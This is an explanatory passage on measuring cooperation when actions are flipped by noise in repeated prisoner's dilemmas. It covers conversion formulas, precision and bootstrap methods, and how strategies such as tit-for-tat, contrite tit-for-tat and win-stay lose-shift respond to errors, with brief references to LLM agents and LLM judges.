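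Using the same seed for the noisy and clean runs doesn't help much if the agents and the noise draw from the same random number generator. Suppose a generous tit-for-tat player draws a number to decide whether to forgive. In the noisy run, the program also draws numbers to decide whether to flip actions, so the player gets different numbers from those in the clean run. It may then forgive a defection in one run and punish the same defection in the other, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the difference to noise. Giving each player and the noise a separate generator prevents this.

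It also helps to draw the noise numbers in every round of every run, including clean ones, and to flip an action whenever its number is below ε. Every flip at ε = 0.05 then also happens at ε = 0.1, so comparing them depends less on luck.

Language models often can't repeat a run exactly, especially when a company hosts the model and controls the software. Experimenters then have to compare averages over many clean and noisy runs. They can still fix the noise draws in advance, so every model they test faces flips in the same rounds.

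## Converting one cooperation rate into the other

Many experiments record only realised actions. An evaluator who knows the flip probability can still estimate how often an agent chose to cooperate, though not in which rounds.

A realised cooperation can come about in two ways. Either the agent chose C and noise left the choice alone, which happens in a share p(1 − ε) of rounds on average, or the agent chose D and noise flipped it, which happens in a share (1 − p)ε. Adding the two gives

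q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p,

and solving for p gives

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

For example, an agent that chooses to cooperate in 70% of rounds at ε = 0.1 has an expected realised rate of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66. The second formula recovers p, the intended rate in the noisy game. This can differ from the rate in a run without noise, because earlier flips may have changed the agent's later choices.

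Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from a test that is sometimes wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that mark other models' answers. Marking a right answer wrong distorts the score in the same way that a flipped action distorts the cooperation rate.

### How noise shrinks differences

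The first formula can also be written as q − 0.5 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 0.5), so noise moves every expected realised rate towards one half.

| Intended rate | Realised at ε = 0.05 | Realised at ε = 0.1 | Realised at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% | 74% |
| 70% | 68% | 66% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 23% | 26% | 32% |
| 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |

The gap between any two agents' realised cooperation rates is 1 − 2ε times the gap between their intended rates. Agents with intended rates of 90% and 70% are 20 percentage points apart, but their realised rates are 16 points apart at ε = 0.1 and 12 points apart at ε = 0.2.

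An agent that chooses to cooperate half the time has an expected realised cooperation rate of one half at every noise level. Over 100 rounds at ε = 0.1, noise turns about 5 of its 50 intended cooperations into defections and about 5 of its 50 intended defections into cooperations. The number of cooperations stays near 50, but the intended and realised actions differ in about 10 rounds, so equal rates are not evidence that the agent's actions were unaffected by noise.

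### How precise the estimate is

Suppose an agent's realised actions include 66 cooperations in 100 independent rounds at ε = 0.1. The estimate of p is (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.70. The standard error of q, the typical size of its chance error, is √(0.66 × 0.34/100), or about 0.047. Dividing by 0.8 also scales the error, so the standard error of p is about 0.059. If the simulation had logged the intended actions and found 70 cooperations, the standard error of p would have been √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 0.046.

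The 95% range is therefore 0.58 to 0.82 with the conversion and 0.61 to 0.79 with the log of intended actions. To match the precision of 100 logged rounds, an evaluator who sees only realised actions needs about 167 rounds at ε = 0.1, about 310 at ε = 0.2 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 0.4.

These figures treat the 100 rounds as a sample of how the agent plays in such games. For these particular rounds alone, a log of the agent's choices shows exactly how often it chose to cooperate. The conversion would estimate that number with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/100)/0.8, or about four rounds in 100.

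Rounds in a real match are rarely independent, because players react to each other. One flip between two tit-for-tat players can set off a long series of retaliations. The conversion still gives the right p on average, since each flip is independent of the choice it acts on, but the standard error above will usually be too small. As an extreme case, suppose an agent plays ten matches of ten rounds each. It chooses to cooperate in every round of seven matches and to defect in every round of the other three. Those 100 rounds contain only ten independent decisions, so the standard error of the converted rate is about 0.15 instead of 0.059.

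The usual remedy is to resample whole matches, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw matches at random from the data, allowing repeats, until the new sample has as many matches as the original.
2. Calculate q from all the rounds in the new sample and convert it to p.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling single rounds would break up the retaliations and make the range too narrow again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) warns of the same problem with resampling single rows of correlated data from language models. If matches vary in length, the number of rounds will also vary between samples, as *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) notes for clusters of unequal size.

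Matches played by the same person aren't independent, because they share that person's habits. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore resampled whole subjects to get standard errors for their estimates of how many people used each strategy. For an agent that keeps learning from one match to the next, the unit to resample is the whole training run. An evaluator with a single long match has nothing to resample and would need to run more matches.

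### Comparing agents with different error rates

If two agents face the same ε, noise can't reverse their expected ranking. If they face different error rates, it can:

| Agent | Intended rate | ε | Expected realised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.2 | 74% |
| Second | 80% | 0.05 | 77% |

The first agent chooses to cooperate more often but appears less cooperative. This could easily happen when someone compares results from two papers that used different noise levels. Converting each rate with its own ε restores the correct order.

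Using one ε for both agents can't correct their order, because the conversion then applies the same increasing function to both rates. With the average of the two error rates, 0.125, the converted rates are 82% for the first agent and 86% for the second, and the gap grows from 3 points to 4.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this with language models as judges. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges' raw scores put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, because both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points.

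Separate corrections with the same formula removed the false confidence but left ranges too wide to be useful. With one judge, the range ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. It was this wide because the formula divides by a measure of the judge's accuracy, which was only 0.094 for this judge on Gemma's answers. That measure corresponds to 1 − 2ε, so a simulation with ε close to 0.5 would have the same problem.

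### Errors that aren't symmetrical

With one-sided noise, only cooperation can fail. If ε is the chance that an intended cooperation does so, then

q = (1 − ε)p and p = q/(1 − ε).

This kind of noise pulls realised rates towards zero instead of one half. A realised rate of 63% at ε = 0.1 corresponds to an intended rate of 70%, whereas the two-sided formula would give 66%. Payoffs may need adjusting as well. In the model of helping in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025), such failures reduce both the expected benefit and the expected cost of trying to help, because a helper whose attempt fails incurs no cost.

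More generally, if cooperation flips with probability a and defection with probability b, then

q = b + (1 − a − b)p and p = (q − b)/(1 − a − b).

Setting a = b = ε gives the two-sided formula, and b = 0 gives the one-sided formula. Noise now pulls the rate towards b/(a + b). Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Its raw scores overstate a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understate it when the true figure is higher.

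### The most that two cooperators can achieve

Mutual cooperation requires both realised actions to be C, so two-sided noise reduces it more than it reduces either player's own cooperation rate. If both players choose C, the chance of realised mutual cooperation is (1 − ε)². It is ε(1 − ε) if only one chooses C, and ε² if neither does. The first is the largest when ε is below 0.5, so the expected rate of realised mutual cooperation can't exceed (1 − ε)², whatever the players' strategies. This limit is 81% at ε = 0.1 and 64% at ε = 0.2. A short match can exceed it by chance. At ε = 0.1, two players who always choose C have a 12% chance of completing ten rounds without a flip.

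The ceiling helps separate the direct effect of noise from changes in what agents choose. In Mahadew and Shock's experiment, agents that infer intentions cooperated almost perfectly with copies of themselves when there was no noise, but their rate of mutual cooperation fell to 25% at ε = 0.15. If they had kept choosing to cooperate, flips alone would have reduced the rate only to about 72%, so the rest of the fall must have come from their choices.

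Recovering the intended rate of mutual cooperation takes both players' own realised rates as well as the joint one. If m is the realised rate of mutual cooperation, and the two players' realised rates are q₁ and q₂, the intended rate of mutual cooperation is

(m − ε(q₁ + q₂) + ε²)/(1 − 2ε)².

For example, if each player's realised rate is 66% and m is 50% at ε = 0.1, both players chose to cooperate in about 59% of rounds. Dividing by (1 − 2ε)² makes this estimate more sensitive to chance than the estimate of a single player's rate.

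Payoffs have a ceiling too. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who always choose C at ε = 0.1 each expect

0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89

points a round, instead of 3. For any ε, the formula is 3 − ε − ε². No pair of strategies has a higher expected average for the two players at that noise level. The payoff falls by less than 4% even though mutual cooperation falls by 19%, because a flip that costs one player 3 points gives the other an extra 2.

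A score at ε = 0.1 should therefore be compared with 2.89, not 3. In Willis and colleagues' tournaments, strategies that ChatGPT-4o wrote when asked to be cooperative averaged 3.00 points against each other without noise and 2.62 at ε = 0.1. Of the 0.38 points lost, flips alone account for 0.11, and the other 0.27 came from what the strategies chose to do after earlier flips.

The baseline has to be recalculated for other payoffs. In one of Fudenberg and colleagues' games, mutual cooperation paid 3 points and exploiting a cooperator paid 5, as usual, but the exploited player lost 2 points and mutual defection paid nothing. At their error rate of 1/8, two players who always chose to cooperate would average 2.625 points, compared with about 2.86 under the usual payoffs.

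### When the correction fails

The conversion needs the right ε, because a realised rate of 66% implies an intended rate of 68% if ε is 0.05 and 77% if it is 0.2. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* describes 0.05 as the usual level for a study of its kind, but concludes that 0.2 fits two of its five main models better. Those figures measure departures from a rule, not execution noise, so using either in the formula would wrongly treat some of the models' real choices as execution errors.

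If the noise comes from the simulation but nobody recorded its level, an evaluator with access to the program can estimate it by running agents whose choices are known in advance. The share of defections from an always-cooperate agent estimates a, and the share of cooperations from an always-defect agent estimates b. These estimates also have chance errors. With 100 test rounds for each agent and both error rates at 0.1, accounting for those errors with Lee and colleagues' formula raises the standard error in the earlier example from 0.059 to 0.066.

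Converting with an average ε can also be inaccurate if flips are more common in some situations than in others. Suppose an agent always chooses C after its partner cooperates, and noise never flips those choices. After its partner defects, it chooses C 40% of the time, and noise flips 20% of its choices. If the two situations are equally common, its intended rate is 70% and its expected realised rate is 72%. Converting 72% with the average ε of 0.1 gives 77.5%, which is further from the intended rate than the unconverted 72%. The evaluator should convert the rate in each situation with its own ε and then combine the results.

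*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists this problem among its limitations. It uses the same correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, and has to assume that its automated judge is equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs of comments.

Converted rates can also fall below 0, when q is less than ε, or above 1, when q is more than 1 − ε. For example, an agent that always chooses to cooperate might have 95 realised cooperations in 100 rounds at ε = 0.1, and the formula then gives an intended rate of 106%. Rates above 1 are common for very cooperative agents. At this noise level, an agent that always chooses to cooperate will have more than 90 realised cooperations in 100 rounds almost half the time.

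Evaluators usually report an estimate below 0 as 0 and one above 1 as 1. Those who average over many agents or matches should do so before cutting off any estimates. For agents that always intend to cooperate, cutting off each 100-round estimate at 1 removes the overestimates but keeps the underestimates, which lowers the average from 1 to about 0.985.

An estimate far outside the range points to a mistake in the data or the assumed noise. For example, luck can't plausibly explain a recorded rate of 99% over 1,000 rounds at a supposed ε of 0.1. The noise may have been switched off, or the column labelled "realised" may hold the intended actions.

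## How noise changes what agents choose next

The conversion formula estimates how often an agent chose to cooperate in a noisy game, but earlier flips influenced those choices because agents react to their partners' realised actions.

Comparing the intended rate (p) and the realised rate (q) with the rate in a clean run gives the size of each effect:

- Indirect effect = p − clean rate
- Direct effect = q − p

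In the four-round example, both players' realised rates were 25 percentage points below the clean rate. All of A's loss was direct, and all of B's was indirect.

### One error between two players

Suppose two players, A and B, have the same strategy and are cooperating. Noise turns A's cooperation into defection in round 2 and changes no other action. The table lists the actions A and B choose, in that order.

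| Round | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay lose-shift | Contrite tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | C (flipped to D), C | C (flipped to D), C | C (flipped to D), C |
| 3 | C, D | D, D | C, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| 6 | D, C | C, C | C, C |

The tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until noise flips another move, together earning 5 points a round instead of 6. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or Win-stay, Lose-shift?*, list the inability to correct mistakes as one of tit-for-tat's two weaknesses. A second flip is equally likely to turn a defection into cooperation, which returns both players to cooperating, or a cooperation into defection, which leaves both defecting until the next flip.

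The win-stay lose-shift players recover after one round of mutual defection. A's accidental defection earned 5 points, so A repeats it, while B earned 0 and switches. Both then earn 1 point and switch back to cooperation. Over rounds 2 and 3, A earns 6 points, as it would have without the flip, but B earns 1 instead of 6, so the pair's total falls by 5. Here, "the last action" means the realised one. If A repeated its intended action instead, it would cooperate in round 3, but the pair would need one more round to recover.

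*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) defines contrite tit-for-tat using each player's "standing", which is good or bad. Cooperating always gives a player good standing. Defecting gives it bad standing unless the defection was justified, meaning that the player was in good standing and its partner was in bad standing. A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and its partner isn't.

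A's accidental defection puts A in bad standing. In round 3, A cooperates and B defects with justification. This leaves both in good standing, and they cooperate from round 4. The flip lowers the pair's total by only 2 points, and they share the loss equally, because A gets 5 points and then 0 while B gets 0 and then 5.

A contrite player has to know that its own defection was accidental. The Axelrod library's contrite player compares its choices with its realised actions. A player that tracks standing can infer this from the realised history, because if it defected when its rule didn't call for it, noise must have flipped the action. Contrition is impossible in an experiment that hides a player's own flips from it, unless the player can infer them from the payoffs.

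### Long-run rates at ε = 0.1

In a long game at ε = 0.1, new flips occur before the players have recovered from earlier ones. The long-run intended rate is the value of p that stays the same from one round to the next, which we find using the conversion formula q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

A tit-for-tat player chooses C exactly when its partner's last realised action was C. Between two tit-for-tat players, p must therefore equal q:

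p = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, so 2εp = ε and p = 1/2.

The error rate cancels, so both rates are 0.50 for any ε between 0 and 0.5.

A generous tit-for-tat player that forgives a third of defections chooses C after every realised cooperation and after a third of realised defections:

p = q + (1 − q)/3, with q = 0.1 + 0.8p.

The solution is p = 6/7, or about 0.857, and q is then about 0.786.

A win-stay lose-shift player chooses C when the two realised actions in the last round were the same. Both players see the same two actions, so from round 2 they always make the same choice. Their realised actions match if noise flips neither action or both, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. This gives p = 0.82 and q = 0.756.

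Between contrite players, someone chooses to defect only when exactly one of the two is in bad standing. Let x be the share of rounds that begin this way. When the players' standings are equal, both choose C, and their standings become unequal if noise flips exactly one action (18%). When their standings are unequal, they stay so only if noise flips the cooperation of the player in bad standing (10%). So

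x = 0.18(1 − x) + 0.1x, which gives x = 1/6.

In those rounds one of the two players chooses D, so p = 1 − 1/12, or about 0.917, and q is about 0.833.

When noise flips 10% of actions, two grim-trigger players end up defecting for good, so their intended cooperation rate is p = 0 and their realised rate is q = 0.10. A tit-for-tat player whose partner always chooses C sees cooperation in 90% of rounds, so p = 0.90 and q = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.82.

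Boerlijst and colleagues give a general method for strategies that depend only on the last round. They write the chances of moving between the four possible outcomes as a matrix and find the mix of outcomes that the matrix leaves unchanged. For two tit-for-tat players, all four outcomes are equally common, so they average 2.25 points per round under the usual payoffs.

| Strategy | Partner | Clean run | Intended (p) | Realised (q) | Points a round |
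|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 2.89 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Itself | 1.00 | 0.917 | 0.833 | 2.81 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (1/3) | Itself | 1.00 | 0.857 | 0.786 | 2.74 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Itself | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.756 | 2.60 |
| Tit-for-tat | Itself | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| Grim trigger | Itself | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.29 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 3.04 |

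Always cooperate is the only strategy here with no indirect effect, because it ignores what the partner does. When tit-for-tat plays itself, its intended cooperation rate is one half. The direct effect is zero at that rate, so the entire loss of 50 percentage points is indirect.

For the three strategies that recover from errors, noise lowers cooperation both directly and indirectly. The indirect effect is larger than the direct one for win-stay lose-shift (18 points against 6.4) and generous tit-for-tat (14.3 against 7.1). The two effects are equal for contrite tit-for-tat.

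Noise makes grim trigger look more cooperative than it is, and the effect grows with the noise. At ε = 0.2, its realised cooperation rate once triggered would be 20%, while its intended rate would still be 0. An evaluator who sees only the realised actions might mistake that 20% for some remaining willingness to cooperate.

Cooperation rates also depend on the exact rule each strategy follows. Boerlijst and colleagues' version of grim trigger cooperates if both players cooperated in the previous round. Two such players start cooperating again whenever noise flips both of their defections in the same round, which raises their long-run intended cooperation rate to 5% and their realised rate to 14%. Win-stay lose-shift players who repeat their last intended action, instead of their last realised one, have an intended cooperation rate of 75.6% and a realised rate of about 70.5%.

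The last row shows how much tit-for-tat's choices depend on its partner. It chooses to cooperate in 50% of rounds with a copy of itself and in 90% with always cooperate, which never retaliates in return. Against always cooperate, tit-for-tat earns 3.04 points a round, more than it would from mutual cooperation without noise, while its partner earns 2.64. With a partner who always chooses to defect, noise raises tit-for-tat's long-run rate of intended cooperation from 0 to 10%, because it copies the partner's accidental cooperation.

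### How low noise and short games change the results

When flips are rare, the indirect effect depends on how many deliberate defections each flip causes. A flip causes one between contrite tit-for-tat players and two between win-stay lose-shift players. Generous tit-for-tat players retaliate in turn until one of them forgives, after two retaliations on average. The intended rate falls short of 1 by roughly ε times the number of deliberate defections per flip. At ε = 0.01, it is 0.990 for contrite tit-for-tat, 0.981 for generous tit-for-tat and 0.980 for win-stay lose-shift. It is still 0.50 for tit-for-tat, because one flip can cause any number of defections.

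Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, established that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels. This result applies to long games, because the gap between the rate of intended cooperation and one half shrinks by a factor of only 1 − 2ε each round. At a noise level of ε = 0.001, the gap takes about 350 rounds to halve. In a 200-round match at that level, two tit-for-tat players would still choose to cooperate in about 91% of rounds on average.

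Intended cooperation rates need to be reported with the match length, because some strategies take many rounds to approach their long-run rates. In a ten-round match at ε = 0.1, tit-for-tat players choose to cooperate in 72% of rounds on average and grim-trigger players in 51%, compared with 50% and 0% in the long run. Win-stay lose-shift and contrite tit-for-tat settle much faster, and their ten-round averages are within two percentage points of their long-run rates.

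### Generosity and contrition

Molander's remedy for tit-for-tat was to add some unconditional generosity, and he showed that this can be done without risking exploitation. Suppose a player forgives a share g of defections in a noiseless game with the usual payoffs, and its partner defects once and then goes back to cooperating. The partner earns 5 points from the defection. In the next round it earns 3 if forgiven and 0 otherwise, or 3g on average. Cooperating in both rounds would have earned 6, so the defection pays only if 5 + 3g is more than 6. A player can therefore safely forgive up to a third of defections.

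Noise lowers the limit on forgiveness because it sometimes turns an intended retaliation into cooperation. At ε = 0.1, a partner can gain by defecting deliberately if the player forgives more than about 23% of defections, so the one-third share in the table is slightly too generous. Two players who each forgave 23% would choose to cooperate in about 80% of rounds instead of 86%.

Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, describes the same trade-off. The strategies that do best among copies of themselves are generally the most forgiving, which makes them easier to exploit. Payoffs that reward cooperation more make it easier to find strategies that both cooperate well and resist exploitation.

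Wu and Axelrod compared generosity, contrition and win-stay lose-shift using tournaments, theoretical analysis and ecological simulations, in which strategies that score well become more common. They found generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players hadn't adapted to noise. If the others had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation, without the risk of exploitation.

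The long-run rates at ε = 0.1 show the same pattern if tit-for-tat stands in for a partner that hasn't adapted:

| Strategy | With tit-for-tat | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Generous tit-for-tat (1/3) | Chooses C in 79% of rounds, earns 2.51 | Chooses C in 86% of rounds, earns 2.74 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Chooses C in 68% of rounds, earns 2.42 | Chooses C in 92% of rounds, earns 2.81 |

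A contrite player can repair only its own errors. If a tit-for-tat partner defects by accident, the contrite player retaliates and regards this as justified. The partner copies the retaliation, which the contrite player treats as a new offence, and the two take turns defecting until another error breaks the cycle. A generous player can end this cycle by forgiving. Between two contrite players, whoever made the error accepts the retaliation without retaliating in turn, so neither needs to forgive.

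Contrition is also safer than forgiveness against a partner who always defects. In a long game without noise, a contrite player limits that partner to 1 point a round. A player who forgives a third of defections earns only 0.67 points a round and lets the partner earn 2.33.

Wu and Axelrod concluded that win-stay lose-shift is not robust. Part of the reason is that it keeps returning to cooperation with a partner who always defects, which is how Mahadew and Shock's learning agents came to exploit it. It is also barely stable among copies of itself. Defecting once against a win-stay lose-shift player earns 5 points and then 1 point from the mutual defection that follows, the same 6 points as cooperating twice. If there is any chance that the game will end before the second round, defecting is better. Boerlijst and colleagues give the general condition for stability as T + wP < R + wR, where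 T is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection, and w is the chance of another round, but the usual payoffs do not satisfy this condition for any value of w.

Boerlijst and colleagues also simulated evolving populations in which random new strategies appeared and high-scoring ones spread. Noise flipped one action in a thousand, and each simulation began with everyone defecting. Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants took over in 79 of 100 simulations when exploiting a cooperator earned 5.5 points, and in 71 of 100 when it earned 3.5. These results are good evidence for contrition when players see every realised action correctly.

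Two strategies that recover well when paired with copies of themselves can still do badly together. When a contrite player meets a win-stay lose-shift player, a single flipped action starts a three-round cycle in which one player exploits the other, both defect, and then the roles reverse. Boerlijst and colleagues calculated that even as noise approaches zero, this pair spends two-thirds of a long game in the cycle. Each player averages about 2.33 points per round, compared with nearly 3 against a copy of itself. An evaluator who tests agents only in self-play would miss this failure.

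### Errors in perception

Contrite tit-for-tat loses its advantage if a player misperceives its partner's action. Suppose two contrite players are cooperating, and A mistakenly believes that B defected. A defects in the next round, believing this is justified. B saw nothing to justify it, so B retaliates, also believing it is justified. A now believes that B has defected twice without cause. They keep taking turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round, no better than two tit-for-tat players after an execution error.

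Contrition fails under perception errors because the players disagree about who is in bad standing. If B mistakes A's cooperation for a defection, B thinks A is in bad standing, but A has no defection to make up for. Execution errors don't cause this disagreement, because both players know that A's realised action was a defection and agree that A owes B a cooperation.

Win-stay lose-shift recovers from perception errors without tracking standing. If A mistakes B's cooperation for defection, A switches to defection and exploits B once. In the next round, B switches to defection and A defects again. After that one round of mutual defection, both return to cooperation.

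Boerlijst and colleagues also proposed "prudent Pavlov", a variant of win-stay lose-shift that recovers from both kinds of error. After an accidental defection, the players defect together for two rounds before they cooperate again. The extra round makes exploiting a partner less profitable, so the strategy is stable under the usual payoffs if the game is likely enough to continue. It also limits the losses to a partner who always defects, because that partner can exploit the strategy only every third round. Each player marks its own defections to track its place in the two rounds, and marks accidental defections differently from ordinary ones. Like contrite tit-for-tat, the strategy therefore depends on players recognising their own execution errors.

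Perception errors do not change the actions themselves, so their effect is entirely indirect. In the example of the two contrite players, both the intended and realised rates fall from 100% to 50% after the error. Without a record of what A saw, A's deliberate defection would appear unprovoked in the log.

### What noisy tournaments add

Tit-for-tat owes its reputation to Axelrod's two tournaments. According to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament* (2025), the first attracted 14 entries and the second had 63 strategies. Tit-for-tat won both, but it did less well in later tournaments with far more programs. A new preprint reports that in a rerun with every available strategy, the best entry from Axelrod's second tournament came 16th.

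In *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) ran 195 strategies through more than 45,000 tournaments, a quarter of which had noise and a fixed number of rounds. They ranked strategies by average score and rescaled each rank so that 0 meant first place and 1 meant last. Tit-for-tat's median rank was 0.34 in tournaments with no noise and a fixed number of rounds, and it did worse in every other kind.

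The flip probability for each noisy tournament was drawn at random between 0 and 1, so noise reversed more than half of all actions in about half of the tournaments. At a flip probability of 0.8, a program that always chose to cooperate would have a realised cooperation rate of only 20%. The strategies at the top of the overall noisy ranking were there because of their results in tournaments with flip probabilities above 0.5, and they did poorly when the probability was below 0.5.

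Glynatsi and Knight therefore separately ranked strategies in the 5,661 noisy tournaments with noise below 0.5. Grim trigger, which the Axelrod library calls Grudger, came fourth with a median of 0.067, and always defect came fifteenth with 0.089. DBS, a program designed for noisy games, was among the top 15 in tournaments without noise but not in this ranking of noisy ones.

Grim trigger can do well in a tournament despite earning 1.29 points a round in self-play, because its score also depends on how well it exploits other strategies. The noise was also often severe. In a long game with a tit-for-tat partner, always defecting earns more than always cooperating once ε is above about 0.28, because the partner's responses are too unreliable to make cooperation worthwhile. If flip probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, more than 40% of the tournaments would be above that level.

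*A new preprint* recommends being generous in noisy settings, which is good advice when noise is moderate and enough partners reciprocate. The population matters a great deal in Glynatsi and Knight's results, where the best predictor of a strategy's performance was how its cooperation rate compared with the mean and median rates in the same tournament. A high rank under noise is therefore evidence that a strategy suited its opponents and the noise level, but it needn't be evidence of cooperation, as grim trigger's rank shows.

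### Agents that learn during the game

Learning agents change their rules as they play, unlike the fixed strategies in these calculations. Mahadew and Shock argue that noise "restructures the learning dynamics" as well as making outcomes more variable. If an agent treats an action flipped by noise as deliberate, it changes how it plays, its partner adapts, and each keeps adapting to the other. Agents that estimate their partner's intentions can avoid some of this, but not at every noise level.

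For these agents, the clean rate depends on when the evaluator switches off the noise. Suppose two agents learn to cooperate when trained without noise but to defect when trained at ε = 0.1. If the evaluator trains them at ε = 0.1 and switches off the noise only for the test, they may keep defecting. Their clean rate would then be close to 0, and noise would seem to have had no indirect effect, even though it led them to defect. To include the effect of noise on learning, the evaluator has to train a second pair without noise from the start.

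## Measuring retaliation and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat's intended cooperation rate varies with its partner, even though its rule stays the same. To describe the rule, an evaluator has to group the player's choices by what the player had just seen. This gives conditional measures, such as how often the player cooperates after a partner defects.

Every conditional measure has a response and a condition. The response should be the player's intended action, because that is what the player decided. The condition should be what the player saw before deciding. In most noisy games, this is the partner's realised action. After a perception error, it is the action the player mistakenly saw. In a game that reveals intentions, it also includes the partner's intended action.

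Using the wrong column of the log makes a player look less responsive than it is. Let responsiveness be the rate of cooperation after the partner cooperates minus the rate after the partner defects. For tit-for-tat at ε = 0.1, the possible results are:

| Player's action | Partner's last action | Cooperation after C | Cooperation after D | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Realised | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
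| Realised | Realised | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Intended | Intended | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Realised | Intended | 82% | 18% | 0.64 |

The 82% is the chance that noise flips neither the partner's action nor the player's reply (81%), or flips both (1%). Each wrong column multiplies responsiveness by 1 − 2ε, so at ε = 0.2 one wrong column would multiply it by 0.6 and two would multiply it by 0.36.

An evaluator who has only realised actions gets 0.8 and can divide it by 1 − 2ε to recover the correct value. This works for any strategy, because noise flips the player's replies equally often after cooperation and after defection. An evaluator who has only intended actions also gets 0.8, but the same division is then reliable only if the player reacts to nothing except its partner's last action.

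### Four conditional measures

The same rule gives definitions for four kinds of behaviour that evaluators often want to compare:

| Measure | What the player saw in the last round | Choice to count |
|---|---|---|
| Unprovoked defection | Both players cooperated | D |
| Retaliation | The partner defected | D |
| Forgiveness | The partner defected | C |
| Exploitation | The player defected and the partner cooperated | D |

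Retaliation and forgiveness add up to 100%. First-round choices have no condition, so an evaluator should report them separately.

Tit-for-tat never chooses to defect unprovoked, but it appears to in a record of realised actions. In 1,000 rounds between two tit-for-tat players at ε = 0.1, about 250 rounds follow mutual cooperation. Each player chooses C in all of them, and noise turns about 25 of those choices into D. Someone who counts realised actions will conclude that the player defects unprovoked in about 10% of these rounds.

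The other measures are distorted too. In this table, the figure in brackets is what a realised record would show at ε = 0.1:

| Strategy | Unprovoked defection | Retaliation | Forgiveness | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0% (10%) | 0% (10%) | 100% (90%) | 0% (10%) |
| Tit-for-tat | 0% (10%) | 100% (90%) | 0% (10%) | 0% (10%) |
| Generous tit-for-tat (1/3) | 0% (10%) | 67% (63%) | 33% (37%) | 0% (10%) |
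| Always defect | 100% (90%) | 100% (90%) | 0% (10%) | 100% (90%) |

Exploitation needs its own measure because some strategies exploit a partner without starting a conflict. Win-stay lose-shift never chooses to defect after mutual cooperation, but it always repeats an accidental defection against a cooperator, so its exploitation rate is 100%.

Looking back only one round can mislead an evaluator even when the log is correct. After a grim-trigger player has switched to permanent defection, noise flips both players' defections to cooperation in about 1% of rounds. The grim-trigger player's next defection then counts as unprovoked, although the provocation came earlier. A similar problem arises with a player who forgives every isolated defection but retaliates after two in a row. A one-round measure would average these two responses and make the player look like generous tit-for-tat.

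Conditional measures also use less data than overall rates. In a 100-round match at ε = 0.1, a partner that always chooses to cooperate will defect by accident about ten times. If the player forgives a third of those defections, the standard error of its measured forgiveness rate is about 15 percentage points. Evaluators should therefore report the number of cases beside each rate. A forgiveness rate is unknown, rather than zero, if the player never saw a defection.

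### Leniency and forgiveness in people

Fudenberg and colleagues used longer histories to study retaliation in people. They had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. After each round, the match continued with probability 7/8. In the main sessions, noise flipped each chosen action with probability 1/8. Further sessions with the 8-point benefit used error rates of 1/16 and zero. Players learned when noise had flipped their own action but not when it had flipped their partner's.

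The researchers distinguished leniency from forgiveness. A lenient player keeps cooperating after a partner's first defection, while a forgiving player retaliates but later returns to cooperation. To measure leniency, they counted how often a player still cooperated when both players had cooperated until the partner defected in the previous round. To measure forgiveness, they looked at players who had begun by cooperating, had suffered a defection, and had themselves defected in the previous round, and counted how often these players went back to cooperating.

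These are the results for the last four matches of each session, when people had some experience of the game:

| Benefit to partner | Error rate | Cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 8 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 8 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |

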